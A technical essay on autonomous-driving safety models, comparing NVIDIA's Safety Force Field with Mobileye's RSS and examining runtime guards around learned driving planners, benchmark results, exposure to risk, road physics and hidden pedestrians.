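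$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x_A}\cdot\frac{dx_A}{dt} + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x_B}\cdot\frac{dx_B}{dt}.$$

Given the current states, car A's command affects only the first term and car B's command only the second. Each car can therefore do its part without knowing what the other will do.

Under the safety procedure, a car's own term is never positive. The core rule requires each car's term to be no larger than it would be under that procedure, so if both cars comply, neither term is positive and the potential cannot rise. If the potential starts at zero, it stays at zero and the claimed sets never overlap. Since each car is always inside its own claimed set, the cars never collide. The model is named after the derivatives in this equation, which give the direction in which a change of state reduces the potential fastest.

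All of this depends on the claimed set not growing while a car carries out its safety procedure. Constant braking meets this condition. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² will stop 22.5 metres ahead. One second later it has covered 12.5 metres and needs 10 more, so its stopping point has not moved. Suppose instead the procedure were "carry on for half a second, then brake". If the software recalculated it at every moment, the half second would keep restarting and the stopping point would keep moving forward. Two cars could then both follow the procedure and still collide.

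Nistér and colleagues suggest a smooth potential that starts to rise just before the sets overlap, because one that stayed at zero until the overlap would give no warning.

If only one car complies, its term is still never positive, but the other car can raise the potential. NVIDIA therefore promises only that a car using SFF does not contribute to an unsafe situation. Ng adds that the proof requires perception and vehicle controls to stay within their design margins.

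When there are several road users, the software checks each pair separately. The safety procedure is acceptable in every pair, so a car always has at least one permitted action, even when a crash is unavoidable.

### Steering

On a real road, the claimed set is a volume, with two dimensions for the road surface and one for time. The safety procedure must then specify how the car steers while it brakes. The car should generally reduce sideways movement as quickly as possible, but which direction is sideways depends on the place. In a car park, the car might continue straight or hold its current steering angle. On a fast road it has to follow the lane, and during a lane change it has to line up with the road quickly.

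NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, part of the 2020 documentation for its DriveWorks development kit, offers all three choices. The default is to hold the current steering angle and stop. Nistér and colleagues wanted an option that ignores lanes because cars usually have fewer independent ways to detect lanes than to detect obstacles.

Perturbation analysis also shows when steering helps. Suppose a car cuts in closely from the right. The car behind may brake, and also steering left would reduce the overlap further. The car cutting in must steer back to the right, but it does not have to brake, because speeding up also reduces the overlap. If another vehicle is close on the left, the car behind cannot swerve left and must brake hard while following the road.

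### Pedestrians, hidden road users and delays

Pedestrians also have safety procedures, but these can be much looser. For an inattentive pedestrian, the procedure can be to run in any direction as fast as possible. This makes the claimed set large and the car cautious. NVIDIA adds a separate check for such pedestrians, called Last Safe Arrival, which does not assume that they notice the car before it is in their path.

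When a wall or parked van blocks the view, the software assumes that a road user is behind it, moving at a reasonable speed. The patent application *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes using sensor data and maps to decide where to place these unseen road users.

Unlike RSS, SFF leaves reaction time out of its basic constraints, because Nistér and colleagues want a standard to govern what outsiders can observe, namely when a car starts to brake or steer. A car with slower electronics has to send its commands earlier. In the oncoming example, if both cars need half a second to turn a decision into braking, the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres during the delay, so they must decide to brake when they are 45 metres apart instead of 32.5. One way to account for this delay, described in the patent application, is to calculate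 the claimed sets from the moment a command will take effect. DriveWorks also has a setting that enlarges the sets at later times to allow for delay and uncertainty.

To account for measurement error, the software uses the worst value within the sensors' confidence intervals, such as the shortest plausible distance. For outright mistakes, such as failing to detect a cyclist, Nistér and colleagues propose calculating the constraints from at least three independent perception systems and permitting the commands that a majority of them allow.

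### The control constraint image

A driving command combines steering with acceleration or braking, so it can be plotted as a point on a two-dimensional chart, which Nistér and colleagues call the *control constraint image*. In NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, a demonstration program, the horizontal axis shows the angle of the front wheels and the vertical axis shows acceleration. Commands that meet every constraint are green, and the rest are red. A black circle shows the planner's command, and a blue circle shows the corrected command.

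If the planner's command is in the red area, SFF replaces it. Ng says the replacement is the command that disrupts the plan least while being at least as safe as the safety procedure. By default, however, the DriveWorks version corrects only by braking. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Actuation Workflow* explains that developers must set a steering weight above zero before the car will swerve. According to the patent application, SFF returns control to the planner once the claimed sets no longer overlap.

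### Right of way in a separate layer

SFF does not require a car to yield. Nistér and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that enters an intersection and stops there, blocking the crossing traffic. The vehicle may be breaking the law, but it obeys every SFF constraint, since SFF always allows a car to stay still.

The blocked left turn works the same way. Braking at 5 m/s², the oncoming car needs 19.6 metres to stop from 14 m/s. If the turning car stops with its rear in the oncoming lane while the other car is 30 metres away, their claimed sets do not overlap. The turning car breaks no constraint by stopping or staying there, and the oncoming car has to brake.

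Nistér and colleagues deliberately separated collision avoidance from traffic rules. They argue that a collision risk is the same whoever has priority, and that basic collision avoidance should not fail because the software has misread a traffic light or a local rule about U-turns. They compare it to emergency braking, which nobody wants to depend on a map. Engineers can also validate a small system for avoiding obstacles independently of the long list of traffic rules. The drawback is that the proof does not cover the decision to enter the intersection.

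Another layer handles yielding. A car is defined as yielding to another road user if it avoids causing an SFF constraint for them and leaves enough margin for them to see that it will not cause one. A car may therefore make an unprotected left turn in front of oncoming traffic only if it will be well clear. The yielding layer must also determine who has priority, using traffic lights, signs, stop lines and local rules.

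Nistér and colleagues admit that this definition is less precise than the rest of SFF. Suppose a car turns left at a T-junction, joins the crossing traffic with plenty of room, and then meets a stopped vehicle. The drivers behind will eventually have to brake for it. At some point the car's duty to yield ends and the duty of the drivers behind begins, but Nistér and colleagues do not say when. They call yielding more of a "polite best effort".

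### How SFF differs from RSS

Both models assume minimum and maximum braking, define an emergency response, and include a proof that nobody collides if everyone responds in time. They differ in their rules for who must act and what the response must be.

| | RSS | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| When a car must act | Its longitudinal and lateral distances to another road user are both unsafe | Its claimed set is about to overlap another |
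| How the model determines the response | By which distance became unsafe last, or which condition held before at a junction | By how each command would change the current overlap |
| Swerving to avoid a crash | Required if the other driver fails to respond and a legal manoeuvre exists | Allowed if it is at least as good as the safety procedure, but never required |
| Response time | Included in the safe distance | Added by each manufacturer |
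| Right of way | Part of the rules for junctions | Handled by a separate layer |

With the response time and acceleration used earlier, RSS would require 54 metres between the oncoming cars at 15 and 10 m/s if both could brake at 5 m/s². An SFF car with the same half-second delay would need 45 metres if both cars held their speed during the delay. RSS requires more distance because it assumes that both cars may accelerate until they respond. An SFF manufacturer could add the same margin, so the models differ here more in who sets the margin than in how they work.

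The difference in how RSS and SFF treat direction matters more. Nistér and colleagues argue that a car cannot push diagonally into a slow, crowded lane under a model with separate longitudinal and lateral distances. The car has to move partly in front of another before it is clear of it lengthwise, so both distances are unsafe for a while. Under RSS, the car would then have to stop moving sideways. SFF checks the actual shapes of the two claimed sets and can allow the move at low speed. The argument seems sound, but they support it with a diagram rather than traffic measurements. Ng concedes that SFF's joint calculation takes more computing power.

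### The dispute over originality

A week after NVIDIA's announcement, Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) called SFF a close replica of RSS. Mobileye matched the terms one by one, pairing RSS's "proper response" with SFF's "safety procedure" and "danger threshold" with "critical moment". It also said that all five of its common-sense rules reappeared in SFF, and that NVIDIA had approached it in 2018 about working together before backing out.

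Some of these matches are close. Nistér and colleagues state the rule that right of way is given, not taken, in the same words as Mobileye, and they cite only NVIDIA's own work. Other matches are weak. Mobileye equates its safe lateral distance with the section headed "the SFF in Higher Dimensions", but SFF has no separate lateral distance. Mobileye also says that SFF copies the duty to avoid a crash where possible, but SFF never obliges a car to swerve.

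The dates do not show whether either company copied the other. Nistér and colleagues cite a 2017 NVIDIA paper on the mathematics of SFF, and Mobileye published RSS the same year. The earliest filing behind NVIDIA's patent application dates from February 2018. Two teams trying to prove that cars can always stop in time might arrive at the common structure independently.

Mobileye's technical complaint was that nobody could evaluate the model because NVIDIA had not properly specified the safety procedure. This was largely fair in 2019. The 2020 documentation lists the steering choices but still gives no braking rates, so an outsider cannot calculate how much room an SFF car would leave.

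### SFF in NVIDIA's software today

NVIDIA's public documents no longer make clear whether its cars use SFF. The 2020 development kit included it as a module. A few years later, an architecture diagram in NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* listed "Behavior (SFF)" beside route and lane planning. The report's March 2025 edition does not mention SFF and introduces a broader safety programme called Halos.

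By then NVIDIA had moved towards end-to-end driving, in which one AI model turns sensor data directly into a planned trajectory. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows safety guardrails between this model and the car's controls, with a fallback plan in case the model's plan fails the safety check. In January 2026, NVIDIA described the driver-assistance software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI stack with a "parallel classical safety stack". In June 2026, it described robotaxi software with deterministic, rule-based functions that act as guardrails for AI models.

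None of these descriptions names SFF, though they share its general arrangement, in which separate software checks the main driving system's planned actions. SFF or something derived from it may still be part of that software. But NVIDIA does not say which rules the guardrails enforce, so the proof published in 2019 may not cover the cars it supplies now.

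## Whether a check at every instant secures the long run

RSS and SFF check what a car does from moment to moment and leave the choice of strategy to the planner. When Sarkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this leaves a gap, they gave their reasons in a few sentences. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. RSS and SFF permit or forbid an action on the basis of current positions and speeds.
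2. Whether a strategy is safe also depends on the options the car will have later and on how other people respond.
3. Therefore a strategy can pass every check and still be unsafe.

Both premises are true. The first describes how the two models work, and the second holds because two strategies can begin with the same action but end differently. Suppose the side street in the left-turn example has room for one more car when the self-driving car sets off, and another driver then takes that space. Under one strategy, the self-driving car carries on and stops with its rear in the oncoming lane, while under another it stops before that lane if it still can. Both strategies start with the same command, so a rule about that command can't distinguish them.

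The trouble is in the step from the premises to the conclusion.

### Why the argument fails for collisions

A bank can keep an account out of debt by refusing any payment larger than the current balance. The bank needs no information about the customer's plans, yet for as long as it applies this rule, "the balance is not negative" is an invariant, meaning that it stays true after every payment.

RSS and SFF are built the same way. Hasuo compares the RSS condition to a precondition in program logic, a statement that guarantees something about how a program runs if it is true when the program starts. In RSS, the program is the proper response, and the guarantee is that no collision follows.

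The planner plays no part in this reasoning. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, make this explicit for a braking filter of their own. They assume a set of states $X^S$ that contains the car's starting state. From every state in the set, the filter has a safe action $a_{\text{safe}}$ that leads to another state in the set:

$$x(t) \in X^S \;\Longrightarrow\; x(t+1) \in X^S \quad \text{under } a_{\text{safe}}.$$

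The filter passes on the planner's action if it can verify that the action is safe, and otherwise substitutes $a_{\text{safe}}$. This works equally well for a good planner, a bad one or one that issues commands at random. Bansal and colleagues assume that obstacles don't move towards the car. In RSS, the condition must hold whatever other road users do within the assumed limits, so the model allows for their responses without predicting them.

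The check also has a long horizon. With the RSS values used earlier, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary queue needs 139 metres and 8.4 seconds to stop in the worst case, so RSS requires it to respond when the queue is 139 metres away. A planner that looks four seconds ahead at constant speed finds no collision until the queue is 120 metres away. That is too late to stop, because braking at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay would take 127 metres. In this case the instantaneous rule covers more time than the plan, and the induction proof extends the guarantee to the rest of the drive.

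Sarkar and colleagues describe both models as "short-term reactive safety". The phrase is misleading because it describes what goes into the calculation, not how long the result holds. If the assumptions hold, a strategy that passes every check can't end in a collision for which the car is responsible, so it can be unsafe only in some other sense.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantees of RSS and SFF have limits similar to those of the bank's rule, which doesn't stop a customer from spending the whole balance on the first of the month and having nothing left for the rent.

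Progress is one thing an invariant does not guarantee. Computer scientists distinguish a *safety property* (something bad never happens) from a *liveness property* (something good eventually happens), and an invariant establishes only the first. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies both models, so proving that a car will reach its goal takes additional methods.

Blocking other people is another. As earlier sections showed, neither model requires the turning car to wait until the side street has room, and neither requires a car that has stopped in the junction to leave. Suppose the queue in the side street doesn't move for a minute. Three very different strategies then satisfy the collision rules at every instant, as long as the oncoming drivers respond as they should:

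| Strategy for the left turn | What happens during that minute |
|---|---|
| Go as soon as the oncoming driver would have room to stop | The car stands across the oncoming lane, and traffic there comes to a halt |
| Go when there is a long enough gap and a free car length in the side street | The car waits at the junction, and oncoming traffic flows |
| Never go | The car waits, and would still be waiting after the queue had cleared |

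Most drivers would call the first strategy bad driving, and some would call it dangerous. The collision rules can't rank it below the second.

The first strategy also depends on the oncoming driver braking in time. Three seconds into the turn, the oncoming car is 48 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 14 m/s. A driver who reacts within half a second can stop by braking gently, at 2.4 m/s². A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 3.6 m/s², and one who takes 2.5 seconds needs 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. A driver who takes three seconds has only 6 metres left and can't stop in time. RSS assumes a prompt response and holds the driver responsible for a late one. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it leaves the passengers of both cars relying on the oncoming driver's attention, a risk the turning car could have avoided by waiting.

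Finally, the guarantee covers only collisions between the car and somebody else. If the oncoming driver brakes hard and is hit from behind, RSS holds the driver behind responsible, and the turning car has broken no rule because it wasn't in the collision. Hard braking can also throw passengers forward without any collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a related case in which a driver approaches a stopped car too fast and swerves around it at the last moment, and the driver behind, who couldn't see the stopped car, hits it. The first driver drove improperly but wasn't part of the crash, and they write that it isn't clear whether that driver can be blamed for it.

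Some of these omissions can be fixed without a longer horizon. "Do not enter the junction unless the exit has a free car length" is also a rule about the present, and software could check it in the same instant as a safe distance. It would prevent most blocked left turns, but not those in which another vehicle takes the space after the car has set off. Much of what is missing in this example is therefore a requirement to keep the junction clear, and only the cases where the space disappears need a plan for what to do next.

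### How the RSS authors plan

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed their safety rules for extreme cases and would prefer that the car never needed them. They did not expect the rules to choose a good course of action. The second half of their paper describes a separate planner for that, called the *driving policy*, which is meant to make the ride comfortable and get the car to its destination.

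The planner gives each possible action a reward. This can depend on the distance to other cars, how close the car is to its desired speed, whether it is following its route and how comfortable its acceleration is. The immediate reward isn't enough, however. An action can look good now and lead to an accident five seconds later. The planner therefore needs a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the long-term quality of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the simplest version, it is the best total reward available over the next $T$ steps if the car begins with that action:

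$$Q(s,a) = \max_{a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+T}} \; \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T} r(s_\tau, a_\tau), \qquad s_t = s,\; a_t = a.$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step. The planner picks the action with the highest $Q$. Under RSS, the choice that would have led to an accident after five seconds should usually end in hard braking instead. The planner uses the value function to avoid such choices.

Their other example shows why the horizon $T$ has to be large. A car is 200 metres from its highway exit. With a long enough horizon, the planner can use the total reward to tell whether a sequence of actions gets the car into the exit lane. If the horizon is too short, it can't tell a good first action from a bad one. But searching over a long horizon takes a lot of computation. With ten choices of sideways acceleration and ten of forward acceleration, each step has 100 possible actions. At 25 m/s the exit is eight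 seconds away, or 80 steps of a tenth of a second, so there are $100^{80}$ possible sequences.

Starting the lane change now is hardly any better than starting it a tenth of a second later, so when a neural network learns to estimate $Q$, its errors easily hide the difference.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond by making the planner choose between larger actions, such as "get behind car number 3, two seconds back, at the same speed". They count roughly 10,000 combinations of 16 sideways goals, about 60 goals for speed and following distance, three levels of aggressiveness and five ways to time the two goals relative to each other. The planner computes a trajectory of about ten seconds for each combination and scores it by its average reward. It then carries out only the first tenth of a second of the highest-scoring trajectory before choosing again.

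They acknowledge two weaknesses in this scheme. The first is that the score for a manoeuvre covers nothing after it ends. If the car is following a slow truck shortly before its exit, the planner stays behind the truck even when there is time to overtake and get back into the exit lane. To address this, they propose using machine learning to evaluate short sequences of manoeuvres, probably fewer than three. The second weakness is that the scheme treats the next state of traffic as a known function of the current state and the car's own action. They call this assumption completely unrealistic, since no one can fully model how other drivers react, and rely on frequent replanning to correct the errors.

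No part of this half of the design comes with a proof. The value function is an estimate, and it discourages blocking a junction only if the engineers penalize it in the reward. Sarkar and colleagues are therefore right that RSS doesn't specify what a safe strategy is. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left strategy out on purpose, and for good reasons.

### The case for keeping safety rules separate

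Engineers can prove properties of a small set of rules that they can't establish for a whole planner by testing it. Suppose a car causes one accident every $N$ hours on average, and a tester drives it for $N$ hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the chance of seeing no accident is at least 13.5 percent. For rare accidents it is about 37 percent, so the tester often can't distinguish this car from one that never causes accidents.

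Simulation doesn't remove the problem. A simulator that accurately predicts one planner's accident rate may not do so for the next. If engineers change the planner and the new version very rarely does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because validating the old planner didn't require it. A proof about the safety rules doesn't have this weakness, since it holds whatever commands the planner sends.

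This independence has become more valuable as companies have moved to learned planners, which are hard to inspect and frequently retrained. Bansal and colleagues trace the general arrangement to the Simplex architecture, which their coauthor Lui Sha introduced for control systems. In that architecture, a complex component normally controls the system, and a simple, verifiable one takes over when the system approaches danger. Independence also suits regulation, because a government could apply the same rules to every manufacturer without examining how each one's planner works.

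The third reason is that stricter rules can make normal driving impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that would require a car to be ready to stop for a stationary vehicle hidden in front of the car it is following. At 30 m/s, even with very strong braking of 10 m/s², the car would need to stay 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, behind the car ahead. They point out that highway drivers often leave much less. RSS therefore lets the car assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. A rule that required a guaranteed good outcome however events unfolded would also make normal driving impossible at nearly every busy junction.

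These reasons support a separate, provable layer for collisions, but the planner may still need its own specification. A requirement to keep junctions clear could be useful even if engineers could test but not prove that a car meets it, and a car that occasionally broke it would still have the collision layer.

### Filters around learned drivers

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests the division directly by putting a rule-based runtime filter, or guard, between a learned driver and the car's controls. The learned driver is TransFuser v6, a neural network that turns camera, radar and laser-scanner data into a planned path and a target speed. The guard leaves the network unchanged and checks its commands against five rules. One converts an RSS-style stopping distance into a limit on throttle and braking.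 The others cover speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

Their stopping distance is less conservative than the original because it leaves out the acceleration that RSS assumes during the response time. With the values used earlier for two cars at 20 m/s, it gives 35 metres instead of 43.

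The guarded driver was tested on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 200 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, each containing a rare hazard. The routes come in pairs that differ only in how the hazard looks and how its parts are arranged. One route in each pair resembles the training data, and the other is unfamiliar. A route counts as a success if the car completes it cleanly.

| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
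|---|---|---|
| Successful routes, unfamiliar versions | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Successful routes, familiar versions | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a collision with a static object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with an infraction for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

With three runs per route, the gain on unfamiliar routes is about 32 more successes in 300 runs. The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and static objects. But the car drove too slowly more often, and the share of routes on which it ran out of time rose by five to eight percentage points. On a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, which the network already handled well, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0 to 94.8 percent.

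The evidence that guards of this kind prevent collisions is fairly good, but it is less informative about RSS in particular. All five rules were active together, so the scores don't show how much the RSS-based rule contributed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also took the scores without the guard from a public leaderboard but ran the guarded driver themselves, so small differences between the set-ups could account for part of the change.

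In one of their failures, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard found no permitted command that would make progress along it, and the car stopped until time ran out. They conclude that a guard can block an unsafe command but can't supply a safe plan that the network never proposed. On the leaderboard, a rule-based planner with perfect information about the simulated world succeeded on 95.3 percent of the unfamiliar routes, 14 points more than the guarded network. Closing that gap would take better plans and better perception.

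The guard is also less independent of the planner than RSS is meant to be. It checks for obstacles only in a corridor around the network's planned path, because checking everything ahead would make the car brake for parked cars and for oncoming traffic on bends. When the planned path curves around an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor to let the car through. But if the planned path is wrong, the guard can check the wrong place.

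### When the car has somewhere else to go

Bansal and colleagues studied the drawbacks of braking more directly, using a filter based on stopping distance instead of RSS. They applied it to an earlier version of the same network, TransFuser++, on a simulated road with no traffic and one stationary obstacle. To imitate a driver that fails to notice the obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place.

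When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unfiltered car hit it in all ten runs. The filtered car never hit it, but it also never completed the route, partly because the test ended each run as soon as the filter had stopped the car.

Their other test placed the obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's path but not in it. The unfiltered car completed all ten runs without a collision. With the filter, it completed only one, because the filter treated the nearby obstacle as a threat and braked. When they gave the filter the network's lane estimates, the car completed seven runs, still without collisions. The safety proof then also depends on those estimates being correct. They justify this by arguing that a car with faulty lane estimates is unsafe anyway.

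They also tried telling the planner about the obstacle instead of simply braking, using a different simulator, nuPlan, and a planner that accepts such constraints. If the planner had begun a lane change early enough, it could adjust its path and keep going, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Because the planner and simulator were different, this result can't be compared exactly with the earlier zero in ten. Still, it suggests that how much a filter impedes the car depends on whether the planner can find another path in time, which depends on strategy.

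*AutoAgent0* (2026) takes this idea further. Its rule-based verifier scores each proposed trajectory for collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If every proposal fails, a language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre such as creeping forward, passing the obstacle or reversing to make room. The verifier then checks the new trajectory. If that also fails, the verifier reports the reason and the model tries again. On Fail2Drive, this improved the success rates of three learned drivers and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. Most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in a collision. But when no manoeuvre passed the check, the car stopped, so some routes avoided a collision but were still not completed.

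A filter also can't compensate for a driver that performs badly overall. In one case in *GuardAD* (2026), a logic-based guard prevented a collision by stopping a language-model driver's mistaken right turn. But the guard raised the driver's route success rate in CARLA only from 8.5 to 12.3 percent.

Planning further ahead made the car slower in *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026). A language model chooses a highway manoeuvre several seconds in advance, and separate software cancels it if the gap ahead or the time to collision falls below a simple threshold, which is not an RSS distance. Qiu and Schotten ran ten short simulations with each of five planning horizons and recorded no collisions. The average speed fell from 73 km/h with a one-second horizon to 50 km/h with a twelve-second one. Ten runs per horizon are too few to establish safety, because their own confidence interval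 for the true collision rate extends to 28 percent.

### What the benchmarks measure

These experiments can show whether a filter catches a driver's mistakes, how much delay it adds and, as in the nuPlan runs, whether a planner can recover after the filter rejects its first plan. But each result is specific to the combination of planner and filter tested. Whenever the filter steps in, it puts the car in a situation that the planner didn't choose and may never have encountered in training. The planner and filter together determine the car's strategy, so neither the planner's score alone nor the proof about the filter predicts how the combination will behave.

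Most of the tests are also too short to show a strategy's consequences. The average Fail2Drive route is 219 metres long, and an uninterrupted run in the CARLA tests by Bansal and colleagues lasts about ten seconds. In those tests nothing else on the road moves, so the car cannot force anyone to brake, give way or wait.

The scoring is also a limitation. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues object that their benchmark's main score, which combines progress with penalties, barely changed when the guard replaced collisions with delays. They want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a crash as different kinds of outcome. That would be an improvement, but it would not distinguish a stop at the edge of a junction from a stop across the oncoming lane. A route can also count as a success even if the car drove too slowly, since 92 percent of the guarded routes had that infraction. A car that stood in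 the junction for half a minute and then finished its turn could therefore count as successful.

Testing the blocked left turn in simulation would require a full side street, a stream of oncoming cars, and a record of how hard their drivers had to brake and how long the lane stayed blocked. The simulated drivers would also need to react as people do, including inattentive people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that proving a simulator matches real traffic is as hard as validating the self-driving car itself.

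## Choices that make an emergency more likely

In the blocked left turn, a car that pulls out and relies on the oncoming driver to brake will almost always be unharmed. RSS and SFF check whether that driver has room to stop, but not how often the car relies on someone else to stop. That frequency is part of the car's *exposure*, meaning how often and for how long a way of driving puts the car in situations where harm is possible.

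Exposure matters because the assumptions behind a check sometimes fail. Suppose, to invent a figure, that in one such turn out of 10,000 the oncoming driver is looking at a phone and brakes too late. If 3,000 cars each make the turn 20 times a day, they will meet

$$3{,}000 \times 20 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 6$$

failures a day, although every one of the 60,000 turns passed its check. A single car has roughly an even chance of meeting at least one failure in a year. Cars that wait until nobody has to brake for them meet none.

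Six is an average, and it holds even if the failures bunch together, as they might in low sun or on Friday nights. Some failures won't end in a crash, because the turning car may clear the lane in time or the other driver may swerve. Waiting carries risks too, for instance if the driver behind expects the car to go. Still, engineers can lower the one in 10,000 with a larger safety margin and the 20 with a different strategy.

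How long each situation lasts also matters. A car stopped across the oncoming lane for a minute depends on every driver who arrives in that minute noticing either the car or the queue in front of it.

### When the road breaks the assumptions

A check relies on physical assumptions as well as on another driver's attention. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the physical assumptions behind the RSS following distance. Its findings are awkward for RSS, even though Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed Weast.

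The RSS formula needs to know how hard each car can brake, and that depends on the road. On a downhill slope with angle $\theta$, the hardest braking that the tyres allow is

$$a = g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta),$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². The slope reduces the force that presses the tyres onto the road, and gravity also pulls the car forward. On a 10 percent gradient with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the result is zero and the car can't slow down at all. Bends also use up grip. A car that takes a bend of 50 metres' radius at 15 m/s needs 4.5 m/s² just to turn. If the tyres can supply 7 m/s² in total, about 5.4 m/s² is left for braking.

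Koopman and colleagues calculated the following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. They sorted braking ability into ranges and took the worst case within each, so the rear car brakes as weakly as its range allows and the front car as hard. Some of their results, with braking in multiples of $g$, are:

| Front car's braking | Rear car on ice (0.05–0.1 g) | Rear car at 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car at 0.6–1 g |
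|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 m | 26 m | 2 m |
| 0.7–1 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| 1 g or more | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

If both cars can brake at 1 g or more, the distance is 49 metres. No single setting suits all these conditions, because a gap of 41 metres would be nearly useless on ice and a gap of 700 metres would be absurdly long on a dry road.

The original formula would give zero instead of 2 metres because it doesn't cover a rear car with much better brakes. Such a car can hit the front car while both are moving, even if its stopping point is behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues correct this by also checking the gap when the two cars' speeds are equal.

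Even a correct formula gives wrong results if its inputs are wrong. The front car may have new brakes or unusually good tyres, and the rear car's brakes may be wet, worn or hot. The front car may also brake on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. Sensor readings also contain errors. There is always some chance of a run of bad readings, and Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car could average enough readings to push this chance below one in a billion per hour and still react in time.

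Some events aren't covered by any setting. A boulder may fall on the road and stop the front car instantly, or the front car may swerve and reveal a stationary car ahead. Another example is a lorry that overturned and covered a highway in slime eels.

Their most extreme case is a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other. The rear car, which has left a large gap, starts down on dry road, meets the ice halfway and can't stop either. The front car then slides backwards, and the two collide at the bottom. Both drivers had followed RSS, but once they were on the ice, no braking rule could help them. Only earlier decisions, such as slowing to a crawl at the top or taking another road, could have helped.

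Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, each with its own braking limits and proof, so that the car doesn't have to drive for the worst case everywhere. The car would switch between regions according to predicted conditions. Near a bridge in almost freezing weather, it would apply the limits for ice before detecting any. If a ball rolled into the street, it would drive as though a child were about to follow.

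This is a sensible way to use RSS, but it moves the uncertainty into the choice of region. They acknowledge this and leave the mathematics of switching to future work. The proof holds within a region, but how often the car is in the wrong region depends on a judgement about what lies ahead, and RSS has no rule for making that judgement.

### The speed before a child appears

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead of a car. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

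| Speed on approach | Distance covered before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 4.0 m | 8.6 m | Stops 3.4 m short |
| 13 m/s (47 km/h) | 6.5 m | 18.6 m | Hits the child at 9.6 m/s (35 km/h) |

Both cars respond perfectly from the moment they can see the child. The second car could not stop in time even if it reacted instantly, because braking alone would take 12.1 metres. The car can stop in time only from 9.9 m/s or less, so it must slow to that speed before the child is visible. Slowing from 13 to 8 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 26 metres, so the planner must start slowing well before the car reaches the van.

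Standard tests largely don't assess whether a car should slow down before a pedestrian comes into view. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem et al., 2023) describes the Euro NCAP version, in which a child-sized dummy emerges from behind a parked vehicle at 5 km/h, half the speed young children can reach. The test measures only how well the car reacts.

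### What RSS and SFF assume about hidden people

RSS has rules for hidden road users, based on the *exposure time*, the first moment at which nothing blocks the line of sight between the car and the other road user. (This term is unrelated to exposure as defined above.) Until then, the car must assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any speed, unless that would be an *unreasonable situation*. From the exposure time on, the ordinary rules apply.

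A situation can be unreasonable because the hidden road user is going too fast. Without a limit on the speed it assumes for hidden traffic, a car could never pull out of a side street past a building, because a fast enough vehicle might always be coming. The limit depends on the place and on who has priority. A situation is also unreasonable if it could arise only after somebody broke the rules. This is why the car can assume, as described earlier, that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance. In return, the car must not create an unreasonable situation for people who can't see it.

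RSS also limits sideways speed, so a car passing a parked bus may assume that nobody hidden by the bus is cutting into its lane, and it doesn't have to slow down much. It may likewise assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step into its path. On that assumption, the car approaching the van at 13 m/s is driving properly.

Mobileye explains the reason in its document on the US pre-crash scenarios, using the example of a child who runs out from a line of parked cars at 10 km/h. The car's camera first detects the child when the car is 0.3 metres short of the child's path, and even at 1 m/s the car needs more than 0.4 metres to stop. To rule out a collision, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s past every row of parked cars, even when it is 5 metres away from them. Mobileye calls this "too defensive". The calculation uses the doubtful 15-metre margin for a running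 pedestrian mentioned earlier, but a 5-metre margin would give the same result for any car that passes closer than that.

The same document sets conditions under which a car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian. The car must have been driving at a reasonable speed. It must not accelerate from the exposure time onward, and after its response time it must brake until it stops or hits the person. Its average speed between the exposure time and the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's.

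The last condition is very strict. In the example, the faster car covers the 12 metres in about one second, averaging 12 m/s. A child running at 10 km/h averages 2.8 m/s, so the car would be responsible for the collision.

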